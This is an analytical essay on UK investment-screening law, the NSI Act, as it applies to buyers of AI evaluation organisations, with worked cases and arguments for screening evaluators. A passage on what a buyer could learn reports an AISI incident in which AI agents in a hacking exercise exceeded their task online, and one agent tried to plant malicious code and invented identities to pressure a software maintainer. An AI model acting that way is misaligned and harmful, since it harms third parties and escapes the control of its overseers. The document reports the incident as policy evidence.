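# Notification and registration duties for organisations that evaluate AI under national-security law

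## How investment screening works and how AI evaluators came into it

In investment screening, a government examines the purchase of a company, or of a large stake in one, for risks to national security. In the United Kingdom, the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (NSI Act) gives ministers the power to do this, and to attach conditions to a deal, block it, or unwind it afterwards. Across most of the economy, buyers choose whether to notify the government. In 17 sensitive areas, including defence, energy, quantum technologies and artificial intelligence, they must notify it and wait for approval. The Notifiable Acquisition Regulations list the activities that put a company into one of those areas.

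In July 2025 the government proposed new wording for the AI area, with two conditions. Condition A covers organisations that develop, produce or modify things that use AI. Condition B covers organisations that test and evaluate AI systems for safety or security, for disinformation (false information spread to deceive) or misinformation (false information spread without that intent), or for capabilities that could endanger people.

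Section 14 of the NSI Act puts the duty to notify on the person who is about to gain control of the organisation, and only when control is about to change hands. An evaluator (any organisation that carries out AI evaluation) does not have to register, apply for permission to run its tests or send the government its findings. If the founders of a testing company keep their shares and never take on a large investor, they will never have a reason to file anything.

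The evaluator becomes involved once somebody tries to buy it. The buyer's form covers the evaluator's structure and share ownership. If ministers decide to examine the deal in depth, they must tell the evaluator. They can also serve an information notice, which compels the recipient to hand over information the government needs for its work under the Act, provided the demand is proportionate. In rare cases a notice could presumably cover test results, but only if the demand related to the government's work on an acquisition.

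### What AI evaluation is and who does it

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it fails or what harm it could cause. In a safety test, a tester might try several hundred times to get a customer-service chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, and count how often it refuses. In a disinformation assessment, researchers might have a model write local news stories about an invented election scandal, then check whether readers can tell them from real ones. In a capability study, researchers might give a model deliberately flawed software and record whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack without help.

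Developers, the organisations that create or modify AI systems, evaluate their own models extensively. Specialist companies and charities test models made by others, university groups design tests and publish the results, and governments run their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Any firm that tries out a chatbot before offering it to customers is also evaluating AI on a small scale. These firms were a problem for the draft, because a broad definition of testing covers many businesses with no connection to national security.

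The NSI Act applies to any "qualifying entity", which means any entity other than an individual, such as a company, partnership, trust or unincorporated association. An evaluator that is a charity can qualify, but a consultant who works alone and has no company cannot.

### Which deals a buyer must notify

The organisation has to carry on a listed activity in the UK, and selling to customers there is not enough. The government's guidance for investors, *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, gives the example of a US company that supplies robotics parts to UK customers but does nothing else in the UK. Its buyer does not have to notify the government.

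The buyer also has to gain control. Under the Act, it does so when its holding of shares or votes goes above 25%, goes above 50%, or reaches 75%.

The thresholds follow UK company law. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block a special resolution, which a company needs to change its constitution. More than 50% is enough to pass ordinary resolutions alone, and 75% is enough to pass special ones. An increase matters only if it crosses a threshold. Under the guidance, an investor has to check the rules when going from 20% to 30%, can usually go from 30% to 40% without checking, and has to check again when going from 40% to 55%.

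A buyer can also gain control with a smaller stake if it acquires votes that let it pass or block any class of resolution governing the organisation's affairs. For example, an investor with 20% of the votes gains control by acquiring a special share that lets it pass ordinary resolutions on its own. The government considers that ordinary contractual vetoes, such as those early investors in start-ups often negotiate, do not count as voting rights for this purpose.

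The Act adapts the test for organisations that have no shares. Instead of shareholdings, it uses rights over the organisation's capital or profits, and for votes it counts members' votes at general meetings or their nearest equivalent.

A buyer can also gain control indirectly, through a chain of companies. Suppose company A buys 51% of company B, which already holds 51% of company C, which in turn owns 26% of company D. If D carries on a listed activity in the UK, A must notify, although it has bought nothing from D or D's shareholders. Under the current rules, a transfer between two subsidiaries of the same parent can also need approval.

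The compulsory regime has no minimum deal size and no exemption for British buyers. Two kinds of transaction fall outside it. The first is a stake that gives the buyer material influence over policy, perhaps through a board seat, without crossing any of the thresholds above. The second is an asset purchase, so a buyer who acquires an evaluator's test software but not the evaluator itself has no duty to notify.

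Ministers can still examine both kinds, because their power to do so covers the whole economy. It already includes evaluators with a sufficient UK connection, whatever happens to the draft. Naming evaluation in the regulations would also require buyers to notify the government and wait for approval.

### From filing to final order

The buyer files online, using the form for mandatory notifications. Officials want the filing once the terms are settled enough to assess. Signed heads of terms, finance in place or discussion at board level will normally show that. The Investment Security Unit, which runs the system, then decides whether the form is complete, aiming to do so within five working days. It can reject a form that lacks the information ministers need, and it must reject a filing on the wrong form.

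Acceptance starts the review period of 30 working days. Officials circulate the details to the departments concerned, and ministers must clear the deal or call it in before the period ends. A request for more information does not pause the period. The parties may keep negotiating during the review, but they may not complete the deal. Ministers clear most deals at this stage.

A call-in opens a full national-security assessment. To make one, ministers need only a reasonable suspicion that the deal may create a risk. According to the law firm Katten, the factors in the government's published policy are what the target does and could be used for, how much control the buyer would get, and who the buyer is, including its past behaviour and any ties to hostile states. The assessment lasts 30 working days, and ministers can add 45 more if they reasonably believe that a risk exists and that they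 need the time. Any further extension requires the buyer's written agreement. At this stage, however, demands for information pause the time limit. Without such pauses or an agreed extension, review and assessment together can take up to 105 working days, or about five months. Ministers can make an interim order in the meantime, for example to stop the parties from sharing sensitive material.

The assessment ends with either a final notification or a final order. A final notification clears the deal, and the government cannot reopen that decision unless somebody gave it false or misleading information. A final order imposes conditions on the deal, blocks it or unwinds it. To make an order, ministers must meet a higher standard of proof than earlier in the process. They must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that a risk exists, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and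 proportionate. They must also consider any representations from the parties and publish a notice of the order with sensitive details removed.

Outcomes in recent cases range from conditions on a deal to outright prohibition. In 2026 the government let a Norwegian company, Lace Lithography, acquire rights in University of Birmingham chip-making patents on condition that it notify the government about certain uses of the licence, according to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026), a lawyers' update on UK deal rules. The same update describes a harsher order from 2024, which made Chinese-backed investors give up Future Technology Devices International, a British semiconductor company they already owned. Outright prohibition is rarer. The only one in 2025–26 was of a Chinese-backed deal with the materials company Versarien, according to Dan Spacie's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*,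 a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank.

### What happens if the buyer does not file

If a buyer completes a notifiable acquisition without approval, the deal is void and has no legal effect, which is as much a problem for the seller as for the buyer. Anyone materially affected can apply for retrospective validation. Once ministers learn of the deal, they have six months to validate it or call it in. Ministers cannot call in other unnotified deals after five years, but that limit does not apply to void deals, so a missed filing discovered a decade later can still lead to an order.

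The buyer can also face a civil penalty, which for a business can be up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is a crime to complete the deal without approval and without a reasonable excuse, and the maximum sentence for offences under the Act is five years in prison, according to Katten. An evaluator does not face these penalties for testing something. A testing company could commit the offence only as a buyer, for instance by taking over a rival without approval.

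Buyers, sellers and target organisations can file voluntarily when a deal falls outside the compulsory regime. A deal that nobody notified can be called in for up to five years, and clearance removes that uncertainty.

### How evaluators entered the rules

Parliament passed the NSI Act in April 2021, and its main provisions took effect on 4 January 2022, along with the Notifiable Acquisition Regulations. The AI definition in those regulations covers research into AI, and the development or production of things that use AI, where the work serves one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. It does not mention evaluation. A laboratory that studies whether models can carry out cyberattacks, in order to improve defences, might well be doing AI research for the purpose of cyber security. A group that measures political disinformation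 seems less likely to fit the definition.

The process that led to the new draft began as an attempt to lighten the rules. In November 2023 the Conservative government issued a call for evidence on how to make the system friendlier to business. Some respondents complained that the AI definition was too broad and covered work with no bearing on security. The government responded in April 2024. On 19 December 2024, after that July's change of government, ministers published the review that the regulations require within three years. The *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024) concluded that the rules were generally achieving their objectives, with a small number of possible improvements.

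The draft followed on 22 July 2025, in a consultation paper titled *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). Its main aim for AI was to remove businesses that only use off-the-shelf tools, and officials expected the number of companies in scope to fall slightly. Evaluation gets only a brief mention in the explanation, where entities that test AI systems for safety, disinformation or dangerous capabilities "are also kept in scope". The word "kept" is odd, since the old text never named these entities and the draft itself marks Condition B as new. Officials may have thought that "research into artificial intelligence" already covered testing, and meant Condition B to spell out an existing rule. But the old text applied only to work for the three listed purposes, and Condition B has no such limit, so the change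 would bring at least some new evaluators into scope.

The consultation closed on 14 October 2025 and received 41 responses, 25 of which dealt with the AI schedule. Respondents broadly welcomed the changes, but some thought the schedule was still too wide. Some suggested that Condition B should cover only sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) or technical testing sold as a service.

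Ministers accepted part of this in their reply of 12 March 2026, the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). They undertook to exclude testing that firms do as part of routine business deployment and IT policies, and to reconsider the rest of the testing limb so that it fits "the types of testing with direct read across to national security concerns". The reply contains no revised text, so any argument about the exact wording of Condition B still relies on the July 2025 draft, which the government has said it will change.

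### Which rules apply now

In the foreword to the March 2026 reply, Darren Jones, then the responsible minister, said he intended to put the legislation before Parliament "later this year", but a later passage gives the timing only as "in due course". A press release of the same day, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, confirmed that the existing rules stay in force until the new legislation takes effect.

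Spacie's commentary of 28 September 2026 still described the changes as subject to secondary legislation. Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*, an undated lawyers' review of the Act's first five years that draws on the 2025–26 figures, reported that the government had not yet laid the regulations and that implementation was expected later in 2026. No report of an amending instrument had appeared by early December. On that evidence, the January 2022 definitions still apply and Condition B is not in force. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the 2021 regulations in draft. Changes made under the same power would presumably need the same approval, so a draft laid in the last weeks of 2026 might well not take effect until 2027.

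After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, now decides the cases. Older guidance still names the Cabinet Office. The same reorganisation, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office. Mondaq's quarterly update predicts no meaningful change for the vast majority of notifications.

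For now, a buyer about to take control of a British AI evaluator has to check whether the target does AI research or development for one of the three purposes in the 2022 text, or carries out an activity listed under any of the other 16 areas, such as defence. If it does neither, notification is voluntary, though ministers can still call the deal in.

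## What the draft rule says about developers and evaluators

Under the regulations now in force, whether an organisation's buyer must notify depends on the purpose of the organisation's AI work. Under the July 2025 draft, it would depend on whether the organisation builds, changes or tests AI systems, whatever the purpose. The draft sets some limits on what counts as building or changing a system, but hardly any on what counts as testing one.

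### The schedule in force

The current AI schedule, in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), covers AI research, development and production only if the work serves identification or tracking, advanced robotics, or cyber security. Cyber security here means protecting networks, information systems and the people who depend on them.

To meet the definition of AI, a technology must make it possible to program or train a machine to perceive its surroundings through data, to interpret the data in a way that approximates abilities such as reasoning or planning, and to make recommendations, predictions or decisions. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees would not qualify, because it does not interpret data in that way.

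The UK Government's guidance, *National Security and Investment Act*, divides the schedule into two tests, one of activity and one of purpose, and the buyer must notify only if the target passes both. The purposes are wider than they sound. In the guidance, identification includes speech recognition, emotion recognition and automated parking, and cyber security includes authentication and vulnerability discovery (finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit). But a company that only uses AI is unlikely to fall within the rules, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *How Does the NSIA Affect AI?* (2023).

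Some evaluators probably meet both tests already. These include laboratories that study cyberattacks for defence and teams that look for dangerous errors in self-driving software, since that work is probably AI research for advanced robotics. A group that checks whether a chatbot will help someone grow a pathogen meets only the first test, because biology is not one of the three purposes. Its buyer has no duty to notify unless another of the 17 sensitive areas covers the group's work.

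### Condition A

The draft schedule in the July 2025 consultation paper, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, has a new definition of the technology. An "artificial intelligence system" is a machine-based system that can infer, from the input it receives, how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions, digital content or similar outputs, or how to influence its environment, in pursuit of some objective. The words "digital content" make it clear that the definition covers chatbots and image generators. It would also cover a spam filter that has learned which messages to block.

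Condition A covers developing, producing or modifying goods, software or technology that use such a system. It also covers commissioning that work, which the 2021 schedule does not mention. A company that pays a contractor to build an AI tool could therefore meet Condition A alongside the contractor.

On its own, this would cover a large share of British business, so the draft adds a requirement that a company can meet in either of two ways. The first is that the AI system is not available to consumers, meaning individuals acting mainly outside their trade or profession. A bank that builds a loan-assessment tool on a model sold only to banks meets the requirement, whatever the bank intends. The second is that the company intends to create an AI system, improve or change what one can do, give it a new capability, or make it compute faster.

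Staff who draft letters with a public chatbot do not bring their firm within Condition A. The line is less clear if the bank builds its tool on a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to. Officials said they wanted to remove cases where a business uses consumer AI as an internal tool without further material research and development. Yet the finished tool is itself a machine-based system that produces recommendations from input, so the bank has arguably set out to create an AI system. TheCityUK (2025), which represents financial and professional services firms, seems right to have objected in its response that the wording "does not clearly separate businesses which use AI from those that develop AI".

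The phrase "available to consumers" is also unclear. A shop may rent a model on a contract open only to businesses and use it to run a chatbot on its website. Shoppers can talk to the chatbot, so the system is in one sense available to them, but the draft does not specify whether this counts as "available to consumers".

Officials said the aim was to cover "a meaningful change" in what an AI system can do, but the clause requires only "a change in the capability". On a literal reading, a developer changes a chatbot's capability by stopping it from discussing medicines or by deliberately making it slightly worse at arithmetic.

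### Condition B

Condition B covers "the carrying on of testing and evaluation of artificial intelligence systems" in relation to any of three subjects: the safety or security of AI systems, disinformation or misinformation, and capabilities that could endanger people.

The draft defines neither "testing" nor "evaluation". A court would probably treat the two words as a stock phrase and make little of the "and" between them. If the "and" did mean that an organisation has to do both, the rule would not cover a consultant who reviews a developer's paperwork and never runs the system. "Carrying on" suggests an ongoing activity, so a single afternoon's check might not be enough. But testing need not be the organisation's main business, and it makes no difference whether the organisation tests its own system or someone else's, or whether anyone pays for the work.

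The safety clause is the widest because of how the draft defines "safety or security". The definition covers two kinds of potential risk, the first of which relates to a system's potential to cause harm through "unintended outputs, behaviours, biases, or failures". The draft does not define harm or limit it to injury or national security. A mortgage model that wrongly turns down applicants from one postcode causes harm through an unintended bias. A translation tool that mangles a medicine label also causes harm, in a small way, through an unintended output. Most software testing looks for unintended behaviour, so most testing of AI systems comes close to this definition.

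The second kind of risk concerns ordinary computer security. It covers how vulnerable the system is to attacks, unauthorised access, manipulation or data breaches, and whether it can keep its data intact, private and available. A specialist who tries to trick a frontier model into revealing its hidden instructions is testing for this risk, and so is an IT department that checks whether its new AI assistant lets junior staff read payroll records.

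The definition has one gap, which the capability clause fills. "Unintended" appears to govern the whole list of outputs, behaviours, biases and failures, so a system that does harm exactly as its maker planned might fall outside the first part of the definition. For example, a company might build an AI tool for breaking into computer networks and hire a tester to measure how well it works. The safety clause fits this testing badly because the tester is measuring what the tool was intended to do. The capability clause fits well, since it covers testing in relation to capabilities that "could potentially create a risk to the health and safety or security of persons".

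That clause is also loosely worded, since "could potentially" is a low bar and the draft doesn't list dangerous capabilities. Helping to make toxins is an obvious candidate, but the ability to write good software is also useful for writing malicious software, and fluent persuasion is useful to fraudsters. In British legislation "persons" normally includes companies, so the security of persons might extend to the security of a business, although the mention of health suggests that the drafters meant human beings.

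The disinformation clause is the shortest, and the draft defines neither disinformation nor misinformation. The typical case is a researcher who tests how readily a model writes fake news stories. But misinformation does not require intent to deceive, so a test of how often a chatbot gets facts wrong could also qualify. A charity that measures how accurately AI software spots false claims online is also testing an AI system in relation to misinformation, even though the software is meant to combat it.

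### How the two conditions compare

| | 2021 schedule | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI research; developing or producing things that use AI | Developing, producing or modifying things that use an AI system, or commissioning that work | Testing and evaluating AI systems |
| Purpose or intention | Identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security | Intention to create an AI system or change its capability or speed, unless the system is unavailable to consumers | None, though the testing must relate to one of the three subjects |
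| Exclusion for ordinary users | Using AI without developing it does not count | Using consumer AI without changing it does not count | None |
| Minimum size of target, power of model or scale of work | None | None | None |

Condition A has limits, though imperfect ones. A company can avoid it by working only on consumer AI and not changing the system's capabilities. An organisation that tests AI can avoid Condition B only by showing that its tests have nothing to do with safety, security, false information or danger.

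The lack of any threshold stands out because the drafters used thresholds elsewhere in the same consultation. Their communications schedule has a turnover floor of £50 million for network providers and a new one of £5 million for most companies that supply associated facilities. The energy proposals include a capacity threshold that starts at 500 megawatts. The regulations also already cover testers in at least one other field, nanotechnology, but exclude services that only offer tests requiring the destruction of the sample.

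A turnover floor would suit AI evaluators badly, because a firm of ten people might have access to models that the public has never seen. That does not explain why the draft has no floor for the capability of the model being tested. Condition B treats a test of a spam filter the same as a test of the most capable model in the world. The draft also has no condition about customers, so a contractor for the Ministry of Defence and a student society are in the same position, provided that both are qualifying entities. There is no materiality test either, so two hours of relevant testing a week could be enough if the work is regular.

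Nearly all developers test what they build, but Condition B hardly affects them because a company that creates AI systems already meets Condition A. Condition B does affect organisations that test AI systems without building them, namely outside evaluators and businesses that check AI products before using them. The buyer makes the same filing under either condition, and neither condition requires anyone to report on a model, as some laws require developers to do.

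Some outside evaluators would meet Condition A as well. An evaluator that writes software to test an unreleased model has developed software that uses an AI system unavailable to consumers, which is all Condition A requires. Evaluators also sometimes fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) to see what it could do without its safeguards. That is a modification intended to change the system's capability. Deleting Condition B would therefore still leave some evaluators covered by the July 2025 draft. However, the government promised in its March 2026 reply to limit Condition A to organisations that create or modify AI systems themselves, which would exclude evaluators that only write test software.

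### Did the old schedule already cover evaluators?

The consultation paper's word "kept" implies that the old rules already covered what is now Condition B. Condition B is tagged as new, but this is weak evidence against that reading, because Condition A has the same tag and developers have been in the rules since 2022. The drafters replaced the old paragraph on activities, so the whole replacement is tagged as new, whether or not it changes who falls within the schedule.

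The draft's structure is a better clue. Condition A carries over development and production from the 2021 schedule but does not mention research. If officials saw testing as the part of AI research they still cared about, Condition B is what remains of the research limb, and "kept" makes sense.

The paper's table and estimates fit this reading. The table, near the start, lists the changes to the AI category as the removal of off-the-shelf AI and the addition of some development work, with no mention of evaluators. Officials estimated that the category would lose between 1 and 50 businesses and between 1 and 10 notifications a year, based on current filings about companies that license other people's AI without developing it. They gave no figure for evaluators being added, as one would expect if they thought the category already covered them. This also means that the category could grow instead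 of shrink, if Condition B brings in more businesses than the other changes remove.

The duty would be new for a group that tests whether chatbots produce disinformation or help with pathogens, regardless of what officials believed. Lawyers have described the change in different ways. According to Mondaq's *Reform Of The UK NSI Act*, the government is adding higher-risk development and evaluation activities. Macfarlanes' *What's caught and what's not?* describes a category refocused on AI research and development and does not mention outside evaluators. An evaluator who read only the government's table would have had no reason to answer the consultation.

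### Does the draft cover people who study disinformation?

Officials also wrote that the schedule would include entities that "evaluate the risk of disinformation or misinformation". Taken alone, this phrase describes fact-checkers, academics who map foreign propaganda and think tanks that write about election interference. Many of them never work with AI systems.

The draft clause is narrower than the consultation paper's summary. Its opening words, about testing and evaluating AI systems, apply to all three subjects that follow, so disinformation is relevant only if an organisation tests AI. The law firm Ashurst summarises the proposal in the same way. If ministers enacted the draft as it stands, the clause would govern. A court may read a consultation paper for background on a regulation's purpose, but it is unlikely to use one to add a whole class of organisations that the regulation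 leaves out, especially when a buyer who guesses wrong risks prosecution.

The summary also differs from the clause on dangerous capabilities. Officials described entities that "conduct research into the capabilities" of risky AI systems, whereas the clause requires testing and evaluation. A think tank that publishes a paper on how AI might help the makers of biological weapons fits the officials' description, but it would not meet Condition B if it ran no tests.

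Some work falls in between. Researchers who collect fake videos from social media and try to establish which model made them examine a system's output without running it. Calling that evaluation of the system is a stretch, but the phrase "in relation to" is loose enough to worry a cautious lawyer. A research group that trains its own software to find networks of fake accounts is more clearly affected, because it has created an AI system and so meets Condition A, whatever Condition B means.

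### Five targets, and a buyer of 30%

The following cases assume that the July 2025 text became law unchanged. In each, a buyer with no existing stake seeks 30% of the shares and votes in a fictional company that does its work in the UK. This exceeds the 25% threshold, so the buyer would gain control under the NSI Act, and the only remaining question is whether the company's work is on the list.

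Under the draft rule, the buyer of a firm that tests frontier models for their developers must notify. Suppose the firm has twenty staff, and developers pay it to examine models before release for dangerous knowledge, hacking skill and resistance to manipulation. The safety clause covers the search for unintended behaviour and security weaknesses, and the capability clause covers the rest. This holds even though the developers commission the work and keep the results. If the firm fine-tunes models or builds test software around unreleased ones, it also meets Condition A. The outcome is less certain under the rules in force today. The hacking tests probably count as research for cyber security, but a firm that tested only for biological knowledge would probably fall outside the AI schedule.

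Employers pay a bias auditor to find out whether software that ranks job applicants marks down women, older people or members of ethnic minorities. The employer must notify in this case too, because software that learns to rank people from their applications is an AI system, and the definition of safety expressly mentions biases. Losing a job because of a faulty ranking is a harm in ordinary English, and the drafters presumably included "biases" for a reason, though an employer's lawyer could argue that harm should mean something more serious in a national-security law. The employer would not have to notify if the software only applied a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, because such a program infers nothing.

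The buyer of a fact-checking company that tests no AI, and whose staff check politicians' claims against official statistics and publish verdicts, does not have to notify, although the official summary of the draft seems to describe the company exactly. This would still be true if the company used a public chatbot to transcribe speeches, or exposed a video as AI-generated, as long as it was judging the video and not the system behind it. The buyer would have to notify if the company began a regular survey of how often chatbots repeat false claims, which would meet Condition B, or trained software to pick out dubious claims, which would meet Condition A.

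The buyer of a university spin-out that builds capability benchmarks may have to notify, depending on what the spin-out does with its benchmark and what the benchmark measures. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a marking scheme, used to compare AI systems. A company that only wrote questions and sold them would have a fair argument that it falls outside Condition B, because writing a test is not the same as carrying one out. But benchmark builders usually also run the tasks on several models, which is testing, to make sure that the questions are neither trivial nor impossible.

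The subject of the tasks then matters. If they are about handling viruses in a laboratory or breaking into servers, the capability clause applies and the buyer must notify. If they measure translation from Welsh, it is hard to see which clause would apply. A benchmark of general programming skill is harder to classify, because the same skill can produce malicious code. The buyer could ask the government for a view, but officials do not guarantee a reply by any particular date, and their reply is not legal advice. According to TheCityUK, some businesses already file as a precaution without knowing whether the rules cover their deal, and the buyer of this spin-out would probably do the same.

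Suppose a furniture chain rents a chatbot for its website, and two employees spend part of each week checking that it does not invent refund promises or reveal other customers' orders. Under the July 2025 text, the chain must notify. An invented promise is an unintended output that can cost a customer money, and revealing someone's order is a data breach. Because the checks happen every week, they probably meet the "carrying on" requirement. The chain might fall outside Condition A if its chatbot counts as consumer AI and it has not changed the system's capabilities, but that exception does not apply to Condition B.

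Perversely, a rival chain that installed the same chatbot and never checked it would fall outside Condition B. So would a chain that paid an outside firm to check it, because Condition B, unlike Condition A, does not cover commissioning. Instead, a buyer of the outside firm would have to notify. The government's later promise to exclude routine deployment testing suggests that its officials also came to read the draft as covering the retailer.

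## The case for screening the ownership of evaluators

The government has explained in general terms why it wants to screen buyers of AI companies, but it has published no argument for including buyers of evaluators. In the July 2025 consultation paper, officials wrote that the AI schedule should be broad enough to capture emerging national-security risks from powerful and evolving technology. They listed evaluators among the organisations that stay in scope without explaining why. The March 2026 reply adds only a promise to focus on testing that bears directly on national security, and gives no example of such testing. The same day's press release, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, describes the new AI rules as focusing on firms that develop or modify advanced AI, and its AI paragraph does not mention testers.

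Any fuller case for the duty must therefore be inferred from what ministers generally want to protect. The government last updated its statement on call-ins, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in May 2024. Under it, ministers may act where a deal could erode the UK's military, intelligence, security or technological capabilities, or could help hostile actors build their own by acquiring technology, sensitive information or expertise. Ministers are also more likely to call in a deal if the target's work is on the mandatory list. Adding evaluation to that list would therefore make a detailed examination more likely, as well as requiring notification.

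In a RUSI commentary, Dan Spacie finds that ministers' past decisions have repeatedly tried to manage three harms: disruption of critical infrastructure or dependence on others for it, damage to the UK's defence, intelligence or security capabilities and their supply chains, and transfers of capabilities that could help an adversary. Spacie does not discuss evaluators, but a buyer could plausibly cause harms of these kinds by acquiring an evaluator's knowledge, changing what it reports, or running down its ability to test.

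### What a buyer could learn

Some evaluators work with versions of frontier models that the public never gets. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute can, as a trusted partner, switch off the filters that developers normally use to block help with cyberattacks. This lets it measure the most that a model can do. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times under these conditions, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

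A tester in that position has a working tool as well as information. AISI cannot be bought because it is part of the government, but a private evaluator with the same privileges could be sold, and its new owner could then decide who uses the unfiltered models and how closely that use is monitored. Even AISI noticed the July activity only because its general security monitoring picked up odd traffic, as it had built nothing to monitor that test in real time. Owners who are neither foreign nor hostile can also pose a risk. The government's call-in statement gives the example of a British buyer whose poor information security endangers a sensitive business.

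The case for screening depends on how many private evaluators have privileged access to models, and public evidence on that is thin. The clearest British example is Faculty, a London company that checks the safety of models for the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI before release and also works for the UK government, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026). Pre-release checks do not necessarily involve models without filters, though, and developers vary widely in how much access and time they give outsiders. The group with strong access may be growing. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first.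 Some of those testers may be companies defending their own networks rather than evaluators.

Evaluators also keep records of the weaknesses they find. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers had tried to get round early versions of the company's protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Until it did so, the researchers' notes showed where those defences failed.

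Test materials can be sensitive for a similar reason. To test whether a model could help someone misuse biology, an evaluator needs a marking scheme that contains the correct answers. Research on safeguards carries some of the same risk. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of filtering training data to make protein models safer. The method worked, but further training might undo it. AISI evidently thought that finding safe to publish, but a private tester that had worked out exactly how to undo a particular safeguard would have more valuable information to sell.

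The government's call-in statement gives a similar example, in which a buyer with ties to a hostile country wants a company whose source code is part of the software that UK air traffic controllers use. Ministers would probably call the deal in, because the buyer could search the code for vulnerabilities. If an evaluator holds a list of unrepaired flaws, its buyer could get them without having to search.

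The best evidence that a test result can itself be a national-security matter came on 5 December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, in a joint statement posted by OpenAI, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, though they appear to be continuing it.

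The developers made these discoveries themselves, and they mention no outside evaluator. A British company in their position would already meet Condition A, so the statement supports the duty on evaluators only indirectly, by showing what someone with access to such models might find.

Most results are less dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic openly published two other cryptographic findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* because neither affected any system in use. Within months it was closely guarding a different finding. This is an argument for listing evaluators by what they do rather than by what they have found, since neither buyer nor seller can know when they sign a deal what later tests will reveal.

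The strongest evidence for Condition B concerns hacking and cryptography, but a buyer of an evaluator that works on those subjects probably has to notify already. Condition B would mainly add evaluators that study other dangers, such as biological ones, and very little is public about what private firms in those fields hold.

A hostile state can also get at an evaluator's knowledge without buying shares. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at RUSI, told a committee of the UK Parliament that British intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned the science and technology sector about cyberattacks, insider threats, espionage and the recruitment of UK-trained scientists who might take sensitive knowledge home.

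But an owner gets a continuing supply of results, which a thief usually doesn't. Stolen results go out of date quickly as developers repair flaws and release new models. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of eight months the previous November. Two newer models then beat even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Notes on last year's model would be of limited use to an attacker, but control of a firm that tests every new model would stay useful as long as developers kept sending it models. Developers might well stop after a worrying sale, but only if they knew who the buyer was.

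### What an owner could change

In an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak defended AISI, the government institute he set up as prime minister, by saying, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." This argument for independent testing extends by inference to private evaluators, because a developer that bought the firm testing its models would be testing them itself through a subsidiary.

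An owner could usually influence a firm's evaluations without falsifying anything. A holder of more than half the votes can replace the directors, who decide which models the firm tests, how much effort goes into each test and when the report comes out. An investor with 30% has less power but may get a board seat, which the call-in statement mentions as a way to influence a target's policy.

An evaluator's owner could change its findings by limiting how many times it runs a test. Early in 2026, AISI tested models on two simulated attacks on computer networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If the true success rate on the industrial attack is 30%, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 3% chance of seeing no success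 (0.7^10), while a tester who makes two has a 49% chance. An owner who cut the budget from ten attempts to two could therefore get a reassuring report about half the time without falsifying any results.

A hostile owner could also do harm by delaying an evaluator's findings. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star. Three months later, the same findings would still have been accurate but much less useful to anyone deciding how urgently to strengthen a network. Few others could have filled the gap, because AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. When hundreds of people can repeat a test, somebody will probably expose a bad result, but that check is much weaker when only two or three organisations have the model.

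AISI itself evidently values outside assessment. After the July incident, it arranged to work with METR, a non-profit evaluator, on an independent review of the incident, although they had not settled the review's scope when AISI published its account.

This harms national security only if someone responsible for security relies on the verdict. A government department might admit an AI system to a sensitive network because an evaluator passed it, or a power company might put off repairs because an evaluator found that models could not yet carry out a certain attack. These cases fit the harms to infrastructure and security capabilities that Spacie describes. A developer that wants a favourable report on its own chatbot, or an unfavourable one on a rival's, usually has a commercial motive, and the damage may affect only customers and competitors. Ministers could not properly use the Act against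 purely commercial harm, because the call-in statement limits the power to safeguarding national security.

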